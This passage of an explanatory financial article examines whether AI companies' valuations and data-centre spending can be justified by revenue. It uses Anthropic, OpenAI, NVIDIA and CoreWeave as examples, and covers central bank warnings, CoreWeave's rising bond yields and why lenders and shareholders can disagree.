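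Sevenfold growth in ten years is about 22% a year. A single year of growth can support very different forecasts for the next ten. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, and at that pace it would reach $484 billion in a little over five quarters. But growth had been 144% the quarter before, and if the growth rate kept falling by the same proportion each quarter, revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year. That seems too pessimistic, because Reuters' sources expected a run-rate of $100 billion by the end of December.

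OpenAI would have to grow even faster to justify its asking price. On the same assumptions, it would need $432 billion of revenue, which is 11 times its annualised third-quarter revenue and four times its own forecast for 2027. It may burn about $193 billion of cash from 2028 to 2030. If it covered that by selling shares at today's asking price, it would need nearly $500 billion of revenue to give its current owners a 10% return.

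### How much revenue the data centres need

Outside analysts have also estimated how much revenue the industry needs to justify its spending on data centres. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia made the best-known estimate in June 2024. He started with NVIDIA's expected data-centre sales of $150 billion a year. He doubled this because chips were about half the cost of owning and running a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin. The result was $600 billion of revenue needed to pay for one year's chips.

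Cahn's figure is out of date because NVIDIA's data-centre sales have since risen to $430 billion a year. The same method would now give about $1.7 trillion. If chips last for five years, that revenue can be spread over five years, so one year's purchases require about $344 billion a year. But if companies keep buying the same amount every year, they will soon have five years' worth of chips in use and will again need about $1.7 trillion a year.

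In September 2025 the consulting firm Bain, using a different method, estimated that by 2030 the industry would need to invest about $500 billion a year in data centres. Bain assumed that cloud companies can afford to spend about a quarter of their revenue on this, so they would need $2 trillion of revenue a year. It expected them to fall $800 billion short. Spending has grown faster than Bain estimated. America's technology giants alone are expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026).

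The formula for a single data centre gives another estimate of what that $700 billion has to earn. Suppose three-quarters of it goes on equipment that lasts five years and a quarter on buildings that last 20. At a 10% cost of capital, the owners would need $159 billion a year to recover the money, before power and upkeep. If compute takes 55% of final sales across the industry, the share at which Anthropic breaks even, final customers would have to spend about $290 billion more each year to pay for the 2026 investment. Investing the same amount in 2027 would require another $290 billion a year.

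OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $17.7 billion in 2025 and $108 billion, annualised, in the third quarter of 2026. That is an increase of about $90 billion a year, less than a third of the $290 billion. The real gap is smaller, because some of the investment serves search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, and many other companies sell AI too. Some of the new data centres also haven't opened yet. No published accounts give total AI revenue, so nobody can calculate the gap precisely. But even if half of the investment had nothing to do with AI, the two developers' growth would not have been enough to pay for the rest.

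### Whether AI shares are in a bubble

A bubble is a period when people pay far more for something than its future earnings can justify. Optimists about AI can point to large existing profits. The IMF's October report says the core AI companies have so far been profitable, which has eased the pressure on their valuations, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026). NVIDIA's shares would be a bargain if the company could keep its present profit and grow slowly. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, so average growth of 22% a year from here does not look absurd.

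The price of a share also reflects an average of many possible futures. An investor who thinks Anthropic is as likely to become worthless as to succeed could still pay $1.4 trillion for it, if success would make it worth $7.3 trillion in ten years. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) accepts that AI could change the economy enough to justify the high prices, but describes this as uncertain.

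Sceptics reasonably reply that too many companies have to succeed at once. On the assumptions above, Anthropic and OpenAI together would need more than $900 billion of yearly revenue, and each would have to keep 30% of its own revenue as profit. They compete with each other, with Google and with free models, and the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly. Competition could keep the developers' profits small even if customers gained enormously from AI.

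NVIDIA's low price relative to its profit is also reassuring only if that profit lasts. If its customers cut their spending and its profit halved, shares bought at 14 times profit would have cost 28 times the lower profit. Investors who think NVIDIA is cheap are assuming that cloud companies will keep buying, so a disappointment at OpenAI or Anthropic could hurt all of these share prices together.

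Debt would make such a fall more damaging. Vamvakidis and Wu describe an IMF review of 14 circular financing deals since 2023. The deals exchanged about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. The IMF economists warn that trouble at a key company would lower revenue forecasts and the value of investments at the same time, which would weaken the debt behind the deals.

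Central banks have been giving warnings for more than a year. In December 2025, the Bank of England said American share prices resembled those before the dotcom crash and warned of a "sharp correction", according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. NVIDIA's profits have grown enormously since then, so anyone who sold its shares at the time expecting an early collapse in AI spending was wrong about the timing. That does not make the warning foolish, because central banks are supposed to worry about severe events that may not happen.

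More recent warnings focus on how companies pay for the AI boom. In April 2026, the IMF thought a slowdown in AI investment would have only a modest effect on financial stability. By October, it listed a fall in AI-related prices as one of three main risks. In July, the Bank of England found that borrowing to buy shares had risen significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). Its governor, Andrew Bailey, said in November that markets might be overvaluing the returns from AI or that profits might arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). He also credited AI investment with helping the British economy.

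Later that month, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It found that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others, although little had spread so far. These judgements concern how much damage a fall in prices could do, not whether today's prices are too high.

The argument that AI is a bubble is most convincing for OpenAI. Its asking price is justified only if revenue rises elevenfold, its losses still exceed its revenue, and investors are already hesitating to pay. Anthropic's price is easier to defend because its revenue nearly covers its costs, but that price would still be hard to justify if competition were strong or growth slowed.

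### What happened to CoreWeave's bonds

A bond pays fixed interest and returns its face value on a set date. When its price falls, a new buyer gets the same payments for less money, so the yield rises. A high yield usually means lenders want compensation for the risk that the company will not repay them.

CoreWeave sold bonds in June 2026 that yielded 9.675%. By mid-October, they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). On 15 October, the yield on another of its bonds, due in October 2031, briefly passed 16%, according to *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses*, a Reuters report published by KSL. In early November, a CoreWeave bond due in 2032 yielded more than 16%, according to Owen (2026), in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*, a summary of a CNBC report. That bond pays 9.625%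 interest, so at a 16% yield, buyers were paying about $77 for each $100 of principal.

Rising interest rates across the economy probably helped to start the October sell-off. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, report that high inflation figures on 14 October briefly pushed the yield on ten-year American government debt above 5.3%. CoreWeave's shares fell by about 15.5% that day. But general rates explain only a small part of CoreWeave's 16% bond yield. That yield was almost twice the average for bonds from risky companies, which was 8.41% according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026).

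The price of insurance against default supports the same conclusion. It rose to about $10 a year for each $100 of CoreWeave's debt, which Reuters says implies a nearly 63% chance that the company will default within five years. A year earlier, the implied chance was about 30%. To reproduce the calculation roughly, suppose lenders recover $40 of each $100 after a default, so the insurer loses $60. The insurer then breaks even on a yearly premium of $10 if the chance of default is about 17% a year, or about 60% over five years.

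Such figures probably overstate the danger, because insurers also charge for taking on risk. Owen reports that insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about eight times as much as insuring NVIDIA's. If CoreWeave's premium was still $10, NVIDIA's was about $1.25, and the same calculation would give NVIDIA a 10% chance of default within five years. That seems far too high for a company with $65 billion of quarterly profit. The insurance price is better evidence of a fall in lenders' confidence in CoreWeave than of its exact chance of default.

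CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff on 14 October that there would be times when the market "misunderstands and acts irrationally". The planned loan backed by CoreWeave's customer contracts gives his view some support, because the rate under discussion is less than half the yield on the company's riskier bonds. Lenders therefore seem more confident that the customers will pay CoreWeave than that CoreWeave will repay its unsecured debts. The high bond yield does not raise the interest on CoreWeave's existing fixed-rate debt, but it would make replacing that debt very expensive.

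The largest technology companies can still borrow easily, so the doubts about CoreWeave's bonds don't apply to all AI spending. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

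### Why lenders and shareholders can disagree

Lenders and shareholders can agree about a company's prospects and still value its bonds and shares very differently. Lenders receive at most the promised interest and repayment. Shareholders keep whatever is left after the lenders have been paid.

Suppose a company owes $80 in a year's time and has an equal chance of succeeding or failing.

| | Value of the company | Lenders receive | Shareholders receive |
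|---|---|---|---|
| The company succeeds | $300 | $80 | $220 |
| The company fails | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| Average | $170 | $60 | $110 |

Investors who require a 10% return would pay $100 for the shares but only about $55 for the debt, which gives the debt a promised yield of 47%. The debt looks distressed while the shares are valuable, even though all the investors have the same forecast.

Shareholders and lenders can also want different things from the company's managers. If the managers made a riskier bet that would leave the company worth either $340 or nothing, its average value would still be $170, but the average value of the shares would rise to $130 and that of the debt would fall to $40. A cloud company that borrows to build ahead of demand is making such a bet, so its lenders may object to plans that its shareholders welcome.

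A high share price is therefore poor evidence that a company can repay its debts. OpenAI is asking investors to value it at $1.25 trillion, but the major credit agencies have not rated it, which Dina reports makes borrowing expensive. Even Anthropic's notes to Broadcom carry 9% interest, more than the average yield on risky companies' bonds in October, though the rate may be high partly because the interest is deferred.
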